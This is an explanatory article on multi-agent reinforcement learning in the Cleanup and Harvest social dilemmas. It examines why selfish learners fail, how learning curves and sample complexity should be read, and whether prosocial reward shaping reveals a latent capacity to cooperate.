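# Sample-complexity curves under prosocial reward shaping in sequential social dilemmas

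## Cleanup, Harvest and why selfish learners fail at them

A sequential social dilemma is a multi-step game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. Researchers use such games to study whether programs that learn by trial and error can learn to cooperate. Much of this work uses two games, Cleanup and Harvest, as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set them up in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In both games the players collect apples, and a player can gather more for itself in ways that leave fewer for the group. Programs that learn only from their own apples usually end up with very few. Programs with the same kind of network and the same amount of training often do far better when a researcher adds a second reward that depends on what the other players earn or do. Papers report the result as two learning curves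 of performance against training steps, one that stays low and one that climbs. To judge whether the failing programs could have cooperated all along and lacked only an incentive, we need to know how the games work and exactly how the learners fail.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. In the experiments discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, so the network's weights determine how the agent behaves. Training adjusts those weights to raise the expected value of the agent's return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

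Hughes and colleagues used A3C, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward normally follows from a given situation. When more reward than that follows an action, the algorithm makes the action more likely, and when less follows, it makes it less likely. PPO, which most recent studies use, works on the same principle, and neither algorithm has any other information about which actions are worth taking.

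With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. The game has a state (where every apple, agent and patch of waste is), all agents act at once, and their joint action determines how likely each next state is. Each agent then receives its own reward. Hughes and colleagues put five agents in each game and let each see only a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself, so none sees the whole map. An agent that trains only on its own game reward is a selfish learner, the baseline in nearly all of these studies. Selfish learners treat one another as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that each agent's environment therefore keeps changing as the others learn.

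### The rules of the two games

Cleanup has an apple field and, some distance away, a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. On each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops above a threshold. Every episode begins with the waste just past that threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. (The supplement to the 2018 paper gives the growth probability as 0.125x at "saturation" x, which fits the rest of the paper only if x measures how clean the river is.) Agents clean by firing a beam at the waste. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) traces the dilemma to the beam's short range, because an agent has to leave the apple field to clean and gets no reward for cleaning.

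Harvest has no river, and its apples, again worth 1, regrow on their own as long as other apples are close by. The chance that an empty cell refills on a given step depends on how many apples lie within two moves of it: 0.05 with three or more (an average wait of 20 steps), 0.02 with two (50 steps) and 0.005 with one (200 steps). With none, the chance is 0, and the cell stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000 and the map resets.

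In both games an agent can also fire a fining beam. A hit reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the reward of the agent it hits by 50, while a miss has no penalty.

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which someone must give up some reward to provide what everyone enjoys. Harvest is a commons problem, in which cooperating means leaving apples on the tree. The games' parameters vary considerably between implementations, so apple counts from different papers are not directly comparable. For example, in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast reimplementations by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), Harvest apples regrow at no more than 0.025 per step, half the rate in the 2018 game.

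### What makes a game a social dilemma

In the classic dilemmas of game theory, two players each make one choice, to cooperate or to defect. In a game of a thousand steps, a single move such as turning left is neither cooperative nor selfish. Leibo and colleagues therefore labelled whole policies as cooperative or defecting, based on a measure of behaviour such as how often an agent fires at its rival. They then asked what each player earns when cooperative and defecting policies play each other.

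Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to any number of players. Let C(k) be the average return of a player that cooperates while k of the others cooperate, and D(k) the return of a player that defects in the same company. With N players, the game is a social dilemma if

- C(N−1) > D(0), so that everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting;
- C(N−1) > C(0), so that cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone;
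- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

Fear means that cooperating among defectors is a losing choice, and greed means that a player among cooperators gains by exploiting them. Hughes and colleagues also require defection to be the best policy over a short enough horizon, which makes the dilemma "intertemporal", meaning that the gain comes at once and the damage later.

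A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C(k) and D(k) against k. The higher curve at k shows which choice gives the higher payoff to a player joining a group in which k others cooperate. The game has fear if the defection curve is higher at the left edge, and greed if it is higher at the right edge. The diagram also shows how many players must cooperate before each of them does better than under universal defection. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call this number the minimum viable coalition size in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*.

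The ends of the two curves are enough to tell the types of dilemma apart. The table shows this for three textbook two-player games, using the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | All cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | All defect | Fear | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | no | yes |

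Cleanup gives players a reason to defect out of greed. In the Schelling diagram that Guo and colleagues measured for the *SocialJax* version, a player earns more reward by defecting once enough of the other players cooperate, because they clean the river and the defector doesn't have to. Apples grow in this version only if at least three players clean, so a player cleaning alone would gain nothing.

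The type of dilemma in Harvest is less settled. Guo and colleagues found fear in the *SocialJax* version, where a single defector ruins the other players by stripping the last apples from patch after patch, but where restraint is the better choice if everyone else is restrained. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports measured two-player payoffs that form a plain Prisoner's Dilemma. The classification depends on the map, the regrowth rates and the policies researchers use to build the diagram.

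Nobody can work out the cooperative policy for these games by hand, so researchers have to engineer one. For Harvest, Hughes and colleagues blocked some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. For Cleanup, they took the cleaning beam away from the free-riders and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage them to clean. A Schelling diagram therefore compares finished policies and doesn't show whether a learner that starts from random behaviour would ever find the better one. The *SocialJax* diagram for Cleanup, for example, shows what players earn once three of them are cleaning, but not how three learners would come to clean at the same time when cleaning earns nothing if only one or two do it.

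### Two obstacles

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why cooperation is hard to reach in such games. The first is collective action. Agents have to arrive at cooperative policies together, because a group can settle into a state that is bad for everyone and that no member can improve by changing alone. The second is temporal credit assignment, which requires an agent to connect an act that is rewarded now with harm that comes much later.

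The collective-action problem comes from the players' incentives, so it would remain even if every player knew the rules perfectly and could calculate every consequence. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a selfish player defects even though there is no delay and nothing to discover. Credit assignment is the problem of learning from experience which actions caused which outcomes, and an agent can face it without any other players. A lone agent in Harvest benefits from restraint because it gets all the later apples, but it still has to learn that a patch is bare at step 400 because it ate the last apple there at step 100.

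*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) tested that one-player case in a forerunner of Harvest. On a small map, a single agent came close to the best possible harvesting pattern and kept its apples growing. So a lone learner can master the delay, at least on that map, where apples regrew up to twice as fast as in the 2018 game. Collective action may not be the only obstacle for a group, though. With five agents eating, the state of a patch at step 400 depends on what all of them did, so the effect of one agent's restraint is hard to detect. Discounting makes that effect count for even less in learning. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 200 steps away counts for about 0.13 of an apple now.

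Leibo and colleagues point out a related difficulty that payoffs do not capture. An agent learns whether to cooperate at the same time as it learns how, and either cooperation or defection may be harder to carry out than the other. They also found that enlarging the network raised defection in one game and lowered it in another.

### How selfish learners fail

The A3C baseline of Hughes and colleagues did not reach good group outcomes in either game. Later algorithms have not changed this. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose trained independent PPO agents for five million steps in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) and found that the agents rarely clean in Cleanup and eat too early in Harvest. These two failures look quite different.

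In Cleanup, the selfish learners in *SocialJax* finished with a mean return of 0. They cleaned about 9 river tiles, compared with roughly 110 for agents that shared a common reward. The game's rules suggest how this happens. Early in training the agents act almost at random, and occasionally one fires its beam at the waste. This makes some apples grow in the field, where the agents that happen to be nearby eat them. The algorithm then reinforces what those agents were doing, which was wandering among the apples. The agent that cleaned may eat some apples later, but only after a long walk, so there is little to link that reward to firing the beam. As the agents drift towards the field, the waste builds up again and apples stop growing. Every action then yields zero reward, so the algorithm has no differences in reward to learn from and the learning curve stays flat.

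Agents in Harvest get rewards from the first step, and selfish learners fail because they become too good at picking apples. Perolat and colleagues followed twelve agents in a forerunner of the game. For about 900 episodes, the agents moved at random, ate the apples they came across and did nearly as well as they ever would. Then they became efficient pickers and stripped the orchard bare about halfway through each episode, so they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

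Total returns recovered after roughly 1,500 episodes, mainly because the agents learned to exclude one another rather than to harvest with restraint. In that version, agents carry a time-out beam that removes the agent it hits for 25 steps. When they used it on one another, fewer agents were left to harvest and the apples could regrow. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, also conclude that sustainability in these phases came from excluding competitors. When Perolat and colleagues switched the beam off, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. In the 2018 game, Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out with a fine, which hurts its target but leaves it in play, so selfish learners cannot remove competitors this way. In *SocialJax*, selfish learners ended with a mean return of 67 on the open Harvest map, compared with 420 for agents with a common reward, and with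 fewer than one apple left on average.

A group's failure at Cleanup is weak evidence about what its members can do, so these results don't show that the learners were incapable of anything better. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had groups of five people play the game. When players could recognise one another and see who had contributed, they organised the cleaning, largely by taking turns. When players were anonymous, the groups failed to organise, even though their members were still able to clean the river.

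For artificial learners, the corresponding intervention is a change to the reward. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty for unequal rewards, and groups that had failed began to clean the river or spare the orchard. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports higher collective returns, meaning more apples for the group, when agents are rewarded for affecting what others do. Such a change may make cooperation worthwhile where it was not before. It may instead provide an earlier signal of a benefit that already existed but came too late for the algorithm to register, or steer the search towards policies the agent would seldom have tried. The learning curve could rise in the same way in each case, so it may not show what had been missing.

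## What a learning curve measures

Adding a social reward, or prosocial shaping, often turns a flat learning curve into a rising one, but this alone does not show that shaping makes learning faster. Learning theory has an exact measure of how much experience a learner needs, called sample complexity, and the published curves for Cleanup and Harvest mostly do not measure it. Their height and timing also depend on how researchers tune, select and score the runs.

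### Sample complexity

Let πₙ be the policy a learner has after n training steps, and J(π) the expected return of a policy π. Choose a target J\* (usually the return of the best possible policy), a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The sample complexity is the smallest number of steps m such that, for every n ≥ m,

P( J(πₙ) ≥ J\* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability covers everything random in training, such as the network's starting weights and the places where apples appear. With J\* = 100, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, m is the point in training from which the policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of being worth 90 or more. Theorists try to prove bounds on m for a whole class of games, whereas an experimenter works with one game and a few runs.

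A few runs give only a rough estimate of δ. If all five runs reach the target, the true success rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. At the same confidence level, ten successes in ten runs rule out rates below about 74 per cent, and showing a success rate of at least 95 per cent would take 59 successes without a failure.

Papers usually plot the average of several runs, which may not match any individual run. If two of five runs reach a return of 500 and the other three stay at 0, the average is 200, even though most of the runs have learned nothing.

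### Several learners and no single optimum

The definition needs a target, and in a group it isn't obvious whose to use. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents on Escape Room, a game small enough that we can work out the best group result. In the five-player version, each player can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Each player who pulls the lever loses 1. If at least three players pull it at once, the door opens and everyone standing there gets 10. The best total for one step is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, and we can count how many training steps a group needs to get within ε of that.

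However, no selfish player is trying to reach a total of 17. When exactly three players pull the lever, each would do better not to pull, because the door would stay shut and that player would get 0 instead of −1. The selfish learners settled at a total of 0. If they stay there, their sample complexity for a target of 17 is infinite.

Game theorists often use a different target, an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. If all five players stay put, they are already in such an equilibrium. So the same run can count as a complete failure or a success, depending on the target.

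Cleanup and Harvest are harder still because nobody knows their highest possible collective return (the sum of all agents' game rewards, excluding any shaping term). An agent's best policy also changes as the other agents learn, so the agent has no fixed J\* to approach.

Returns can fall even as agents get better at what their rewards encourage. In Wu and Silva's Harvest experiments, the selfish learners' average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to roughly 50 as they learned to deplete the apples. With a threshold of 60, these agents would count as successful if we looked only at the first crossing, but not under the formal definition, which requires the learner to stay above the target.

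### Four numbers from a curve

In practice, we can describe a learning curve with four simpler quantities:

- the initial level, before the agent has learned anything;
- the number of steps to a threshold;
- the final level, usually an average over the last part of training;
- the area under the curve, which gives the average return over training when divided by the number of steps.

These quantities can rank two learners differently. In an invented example, both learners start with a collective return of 0 and train for 300 million steps. The selfish learner's return rises by 2 per million steps until it levels off at 89. The shaped learner's return stays at 0 for 50 million steps, then rises by 4 per million steps until it levels off at 300.

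| Measure | Selfish learner | Shaped learner |
|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to a return of 80 | 40 million | 70 million |
| Steps to a return of 200 | not reached in 300 million | 100 million |
| Final level | 89 | 300 |
| Average return, first 100 million steps | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| Average return, all 300 million steps | 82.4 | 212.5 |

The selfish learner reaches 80 sooner and has the higher average over the first 100 million steps. Only the shaped learner reaches 200, which it does after 100 million steps.

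The shaped learner reached 200 after 100 million steps, but the selfish learner had not reached it when the experiment ended at 300 million. The selfish learner might get there after 310 million steps, after 3 billion, or never, so the ratio of their step counts is either above 3 or not finite. Statisticians call the selfish learner's result censored, because the experiment ended before the event happened. Reporting that shaping makes learning "three times faster" would present a lower bound as an estimate.

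A learner with a flat curve might still have improved with more training. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, returns recovered only after roughly 1,500 episodes, so a researcher who stopped at 1,200 would have missed the recovery. A falling learning rate can also flatten a curve, because it shrinks each change to the weights. In the Cleanup baseline of Jaques and colleagues, the rate fell during training from 0.00126 to 0.000012, about a hundredth of its initial value. By the end, the network could change only slowly, whatever rewards it received.

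Learning faster and ending higher are different results. To show that one learner is faster, we need both to reach the same level. Wu and Silva gave agents an extra reward for having a good reputation and varied how far opinions about an agent could spread. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents in every version ended up cooperating in about 95 per cent of rounds, so their learning speeds could be compared, though the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. In Harvest, the version that shared opinions with everyone improved more slowly at first but had the highest return after about 5,000 episodes.

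In most published comparisons of shaped and selfish learners in Cleanup and Harvest, the shaped learner ends higher. The selfish baseline of Jaques and colleagues finished at 89 in Cleanup, below all their influence-rewarded agents, and the selfish learners in *SocialJax* finished at 0. No finite speed ratio can be calculated at levels that only the shaped learners reached.

### Tuning, seeds and schedules

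A researcher must choose many settings for a learning algorithm, such as the learning rate and the weight of the social reward. Jaques and colleagues tested random combinations of these settings with five seeds each (a seed fixes the random numbers in a run) and plotted the best combination for each method.

Picking the best result favours lucky runs as well as good settings. Suppose that 50 settings all have a true return of 100, and that the average of five runs has a standard error of 10. The best of the 50 averages will be about 122 by luck alone. Jaques and colleagues searched over settings for the baselines too, so luck could raise both curves, but it raises a curve more when runs vary more or researchers try more settings. They also plotted the five best settings for each method together, and the influence agents were still ahead.

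A learning curve doesn't include the steps used to search for settings. Testing 50 settings with five runs of 300 million steps each would take 75 billion steps, but the plotted curve would end at 300 million.

Mohamed and colleagues separated tuning from evaluation. They chose settings using three seeds, scoring each setting by its mean minus its standard deviation, and then trained with the chosen settings on eight new seeds. A lucky run during tuning could still lead them to a poor setting, but it couldn't raise the curve they reported.

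Eight training runs leave considerable uncertainty about the mean. A 95 per cent Student-t interval, which Mohamed and colleagues used, extends 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean with eight runs and 1.24 with five. Jaques and colleagues plotted 99.5 per cent intervals, which are wider for the same data, while Wu and Silva shaded the variance across ten runs, so readers can't directly compare the widths of shaded bands between papers. Plotting more points on a curve doesn't make up for having few runs, because neighbouring points come from the same runs and tend to rise and fall together.

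The social reward may not be at full strength from the start. Jaques and colleagues increased the weight of the influence reward gradually, over 20 to 350 million steps, and noted that this sometimes delayed the improvement. If the weight grows linearly over 140 million steps, the reward is only at half strength after 70 million. The curve then measures learning time under the whole training schedule, which may be longer than an agent would need with the full influence reward from the start. Mohamed and colleagues likewise switched off the social term at first for agents that had to learn to estimate other agents' rewards.

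Jaques and colleagues also discarded every Harvest run in which one agent never learned to collect apples, as they say earlier work had done. In such runs, the other agents have one fewer competitor and can harvest sustainably more easily, so collective return is very high. Discarding them prevents a failure to learn from being counted as cooperation. But the remaining runs show only how well a group does given that all its members learned to collect apples, not how often training produces such a group, which is what δ measures. If one method loses more runs than another, the exclusion can also affect the comparison between the methods.

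### What collective return leaves out

Hughes and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Besides collective return, they measured equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality) and sustainability (the average time step at which agents collect rewards). For Cleanup, they also counted the waste cells that agents cleaned.

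In a second analysis, Jaques and colleagues multiplied collective return by equality. If four of five agents earn the same amount and the fifth earns nothing, equality is 0.8, so a collective return of 1,000 would count as 800. This penalises groups with an agent that doesn't eat without removing them from the data, though a group can still score well if its total is high enough. The influence agents again finished highest.

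Unequal groups are common in Cleanup, where some agents can clean while others eat. In the study by Mohamed and colleagues, each agent in one group received a bonus based on what the others earned, and the group's collective return was about 1,530. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Another group, trained with inequity aversion (a penalty for earning more or less than others), had a collective return about 12 per cent lower but shared the work and the apples almost equally.

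Mohamed and colleagues compared two groups of agents, one more productive and the other more equal, by Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that drops sharply when any agent earns very little. The more productive group scored 70 and the more equal one 270. Which group cooperated better depends on whether cooperation means producing a lot or sharing the burden.

Fines create a different problem in Harvest, because each hit with the fining beam lowers the collective return by 51 without removing any apples. Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to earning less than others harvested more sustainably but lost large amounts to fines, so their collective return understated how many apples they ate. In the version by Mohamed and colleagues, inequity-averse agents that could see the others' true rewards ended with an average collective return of −1,935, equivalent to the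 penalty from about 38 hits. Such a return can't be used to judge how well the agents managed the apples.

In versions with a time-out beam, agents can raise collective return by knocking rivals out of play. This can also raise sustainability, because a late average harvest time may mean either that agents left apples to regrow or that they excluded their rivals. Wu and Silva therefore also measured peacefulness, the average number of agents in play. Of their three reputation systems, sharing opinions with everyone gave the highest return and sustainability, but lower equality and slightly lower peacefulness. They suggest that agents with bad reputations may have suffered repeated time-outs, which would mean that part of the higher curve came from exclusion.

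Direct counts of behaviour help, but they can also mislead. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map in Harvest. This count can be high because agents are harvesting with restraint or because they collect no apples at all.

### Comparing training budgets

The amount of training varies enormously between studies.

| Study | Amount of training | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | hundreds of millions of steps | 5 seeds for each setting |
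| Guo and colleagues, Cleanup | 300 million steps | 1 seed in the listed settings |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Cleanup and Harvest | 5 million steps, or 7 million with a limited view | 8 new seeds |
| Wu and Silva, Harvest | more than 5,000 episodes | 10 runs |

Guo and colleagues also report that their software can run a billion steps of a simple game called Coins within 3 hours. An older suite, Melting Pot, needs about 150 or 1,300 hours for the same number of steps, depending on the training library. Higher step counts therefore partly reflect faster simulation.

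A method trained for 5 million steps is not necessarily 60 times as efficient as one trained for 300 million, because the maps, regrowth rates and agents' views differ. Agents in the main experiments of Mohamed and colleagues saw the whole map, while those in *SocialJax* saw an 11 by 11 window. A "step" can also mean either one move by the whole group or one move by a single agent, so step counts for the same five-player training run can differ by a factor of five. In the main PPO experiments in *SocialJax*, all agents share one network that learns from everyone's experience at once, whereas each agent of Mohamed and colleagues learned from its own rewards with a separate network.

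Papers also differ in how they define the return on the vertical axis. Wu and Silva report the average per agent, so a return of 110 in their ten-player game corresponds to a collective return of 1,100. Hughes and colleagues describe collective return as a sum, but their formula also divides it by the length of the episode.

Even within *SocialJax*, the same number of steps can involve very different amounts of learning. The settings for independent PPO agents in Cleanup run 256 copies of the game for 1,000 steps each between rounds of updates, so 300 million steps allow about 1,170 rounds. The settings for MAPPO, a version of PPO that uses information from all agents during training, collect only 400 steps between rounds. That allows 750,000 rounds in the same 300 million steps, although each round makes far fewer changes to the network.

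## Capacity, incentive, signal and bias

Whether selfish learners could have cooperated all along, and needed only a better signal, depends on what they lacked and on what "could" means.

### What a failing learner may lack

A network's design fixes the set of policies it can compute, and training can only select from that set. A network has the representational capacity to cooperate if the set includes the cooperative policy. Some networks lack this capacity even for quite simple policies. In a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, a suite of games that tests agents with unfamiliar partners, one team programmed its Cleanup agents by hand. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how an agent with the cleaning role switches to harvesting after 20 steps in the water without seeing waste, and goes back to cleaning after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple.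 A network that receives only the current image and has no memory can't follow this rule, whatever the reward, because bare grass looks the same on the first step as on the third.

A learner may have a capable network and still lack an incentive to clean. Suppose an agent gives up 3 apples to clean, its work makes 10 apples grow, and the agents already in the field eat 9 of them. The cleaner loses 2 apples overall, so a better learning algorithm would not lead it to clean.

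If the same agent plays alone, it gets all 10 apples and so has an incentive to clean. It may still lack a usable signal, because it reaches its first apple only after a long walk back to the field. The A3C learners used by Hughes and colleagues estimate an action's value from the rewards of the next few steps plus the network's estimate of what will follow. If the apple comes later than those few steps, cleaning gets credit only once the network has learned to assign a higher value to states with a cleaner river.

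Even a prompt reward doesn't help if the agent rarely does what earns it. In the 2018 games, agents choose among 8 to 10 actions. An agent choosing at random among nine actions would produce a particular sequence of ten moves about once in 3.5 billion tries. Many routes lead to the river, so the real odds of hitting the waste are far better, but the agent may still clean too rarely to learn that cleaning is rewarded. It lacks a helpful inductive bias. An agent that tended to repeat each move for several steps would wander further and reach the river more often, with no change to the reward.

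Hughes and colleagues use the term "inductive biases" more broadly, to include social preferences such as inequity aversion. But a penalty for inequality works through the reward, so it may also supply an incentive or a signal. Calling it a bias doesn't establish which of these explains its effect.

An agent may also be unable to observe the information it needs when it acts. An agent looking at bare grass, with the river out of view, can't tell whether nobody is cleaning or two others have just started and apples will soon grow. It should go and clean in the first case and perhaps stay in the second. The same network could distinguish the two cases if the researcher added the waste level to its input.

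A learner can lack several of these things at once, and more of one can make up for too little of another. For example, a large enough reward for cleaning can outweigh a long delay. So when a remedy works, we can't conclude that it supplied what was missing.

### Two senses of "present"

The claim that selfish learners had the capacity to cooperate is ambiguous. It may mean that an untrained network of this kind could learn to cooperate, or that the trained selfish agent can already cooperate but doesn't. A person who speaks only English has the capacity to hold a conversation in Mandarin only in the first sense, because they would have to learn the language first.

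Cognitive scientists study "already can" abilities by separating competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When researchers showed infants objects that seemed to float, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface. The infants expected things to fall, but their poor motor control had hidden this. Separating competence from performance can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case only its vocal tract prevented it from speaking, but it never acquired the grammar.

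In the infant experiments, the researchers changed only the test, whereas prosocial shaping changes the learner. The shaped agent starts from random weights and trains on a different reward than the selfish agent does, so it ends up with different weights. Its success therefore supports only the "could learn to" claim.

What a network design can learn is easily confused with what a particular trained network can do. Firestone discusses image-recognition networks that labelled a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant. When other researchers trained networks on images in which texture didn't indicate the object, those networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could classify by shape all along but didn't until their environment required it. That is true of the network design, but the networks that chose the "elephant" label may have lacked this ability,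 since producing it took different training.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a stricter test. On their account, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They suggest counting an output as a try if it changes when the relevant part of the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A language model told to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add. To apply this test in Cleanup, a researcher could move the waste and see whether the agent's beam follows it.

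An untrained network fails this test because it hits waste only by chance. A trained selfish agent that never cleans is harder to judge because it makes no attempts. Harding and Sharadin consider a version of their account that also requires some successful action to be available to the model. For language models, they suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to take the action. By that standard, an agent whose probability of cleaning has fallen almost to zero hardly has the ability. Harding and Sharadin leave open what should count as trying for agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

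They also identify a model by its architecture and weights, so further training produces a new model. But they accept that if a little extra training brings out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. To get this evidence in Cleanup, a researcher would have to train the finished selfish agent with the social reward added, for a small fraction of the original training time. Comparing two agents trained from random weights does not provide it.

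More direct evidence would be one agent behaving differently in different circumstances. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes an example in Cleanup, with partners that start cleaning when they see another agent clean. Some agents got these partners to clean by cleaning first, then switched to eating apples full time even though they were able to clean.

### Measuring ability and tendency

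A low score in Cleanup may mean that agents are unable to clean or that they are not inclined to. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the two differently. For an ability, more is never worse. The probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success rises with ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a tendency, which they call a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure:

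P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. In Cleanup, skill with the beam is an ability. The inclination to clean is a tendency, because apples don't grow if nobody cleans and go uneaten if everyone cleans all the time.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on language models, using questions easy enough that failures would mostly reflect tendencies such as risk aversion. They raised or lowered these tendencies and found that ability and tendency together predicted success better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits, using instructions to shift a model's behaviour. Because the weights stay fixed, such a shift can show what a trained model can already do.

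For game-playing agents, the closest equivalent is a set of ability profiles that *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted to entries in the Melting Pot contest. It built on *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which infers what a system lacks from how its results vary across tasks with different demands. For example, an agent that does well except in games that call for reciprocity probably lacks reciprocity.

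The contest tested entries in 51 new scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues used seven social demands, each present or absent in a given scenario. Their model multiplies the expected score by θ, the entry's ability to meet a demand, for each demand that is present, and by a base rate ρ for each that is absent. The expected score in a scenario with no demands is therefore ρ⁷. The table applies the formula to two entries, using their average estimates for ρ and θ.

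| Entry | Base rate ρ | Reciprocity θ | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4, entry 17 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Team 1's entry does better when there is no social demand and loses half its expected score when it has to reciprocate. Similarly, higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base rates, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. An entry may therefore score highly on a test of cooperation for reasons that have little to do with cooperating.

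However, the model estimates these "abilities" from scores alone. An agent that can reciprocate but is disposed to defect may get the same low θ as an agent that doesn't know how to reciprocate. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for them are uncertain. Definitions can also fail to separate skill from disposition. The announcement of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. An agent could fall short of this through lack of skill or through indifference to others.

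### From the curves to a missing signal

The argument from learning curves to a hidden capacity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The shaped and selfish learners have the same network, algorithm, observations and training budget.
2. The shaped learner cooperates sooner or more.
3. The shaping term adds a signal or a bias, and no ability.
4. So the capacity to cooperate was present in the selfish learner, and only the signal or bias was missing.

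Part of the conclusion follows without premise 3. If the shaped network cooperates with certain weights, a selfish learner with the same architecture and inputs would also cooperate with those weights, so it had the capacity to represent a cooperative policy. Training on a common reward can establish this in the same way.

A social reward is a number that the algorithm receives during training, so it adds no units or connections to the network. If the reward isn't also an input to the policy, the researcher can remove it after training without changing the agent's behavior.

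The selfish learners also do badly by their own standard, because a group that ends up with no apples has missed an outcome that would have given its members more reward. Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system" that penalises an agent soon after it defects. Perhaps shaping only helps the agents learn sooner what they would eventually have learned from the game without it.

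But premise 3 rules out added ability and doesn't cover incentive. The group may instead have missed the better outcome because each member gains by leaving the work to others.

### Where the argument could fail

Any difference between the learners other than the reward counts against premise 1. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe a running total of every player's recent rewards. If a selfish baseline doesn't get the same input, the shaped learners may do better because they have more information. Even the claim about representational capacity is then in doubt, since the cooperative policy may rely on an input the selfish network lacks. An extra module that predicts other agents' actions or a more thorough hyperparameter search raises the same problem.

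Premise 2 fails if the difference is no larger than the variation between runs, or if the higher return comes from driving rivals away. If the selfish learner eventually reaches the shaped learner's level of cooperation and stays there, its own reward was enough to get it there, and the conclusion is fairly safe. If it never reaches that level, a missing incentive explains the curves just as well as a missing signal.

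Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because most social rewards change the agents' incentives. In the earlier example, an agent loses 2 apples by cleaning while the others gain 9. If its training reward also includes a quarter of what the others earn, cleaning is worth −2 + 0.25 × 9 = +0.25 and becomes the better choice, as it would with any share above two ninths. Even a player with perfect foresight, which needs no help from earlier signals, would change its behaviour. Hughes and colleagues say that inequity aversion changes the effective payoffs as well as helping with credit assignment. Potential-based shaping is an exception, because it leaves the best replies unchanged.

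A researcher can test premise 3 by comparing an agent's best reply to the same partners with and without the added reward term. If cooperating is the best reply only with the term, the shaping has supplied an incentive, which counts against the premise. It would also count against the premise if trained cooperators went back to free-riding when training continued on the game reward alone.

The shaping may also have given agents the solution. The hand-programmed contest agents are the extreme case because they have nothing left to learn. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water become cleaners and the others at the starting wall become harvesters. Another team trained its agents but penalised them for lingering in open spaces, in empty orchards and by clean stretches of river. These penalties discourage idling in many places, though they don't specify that agents should clean.

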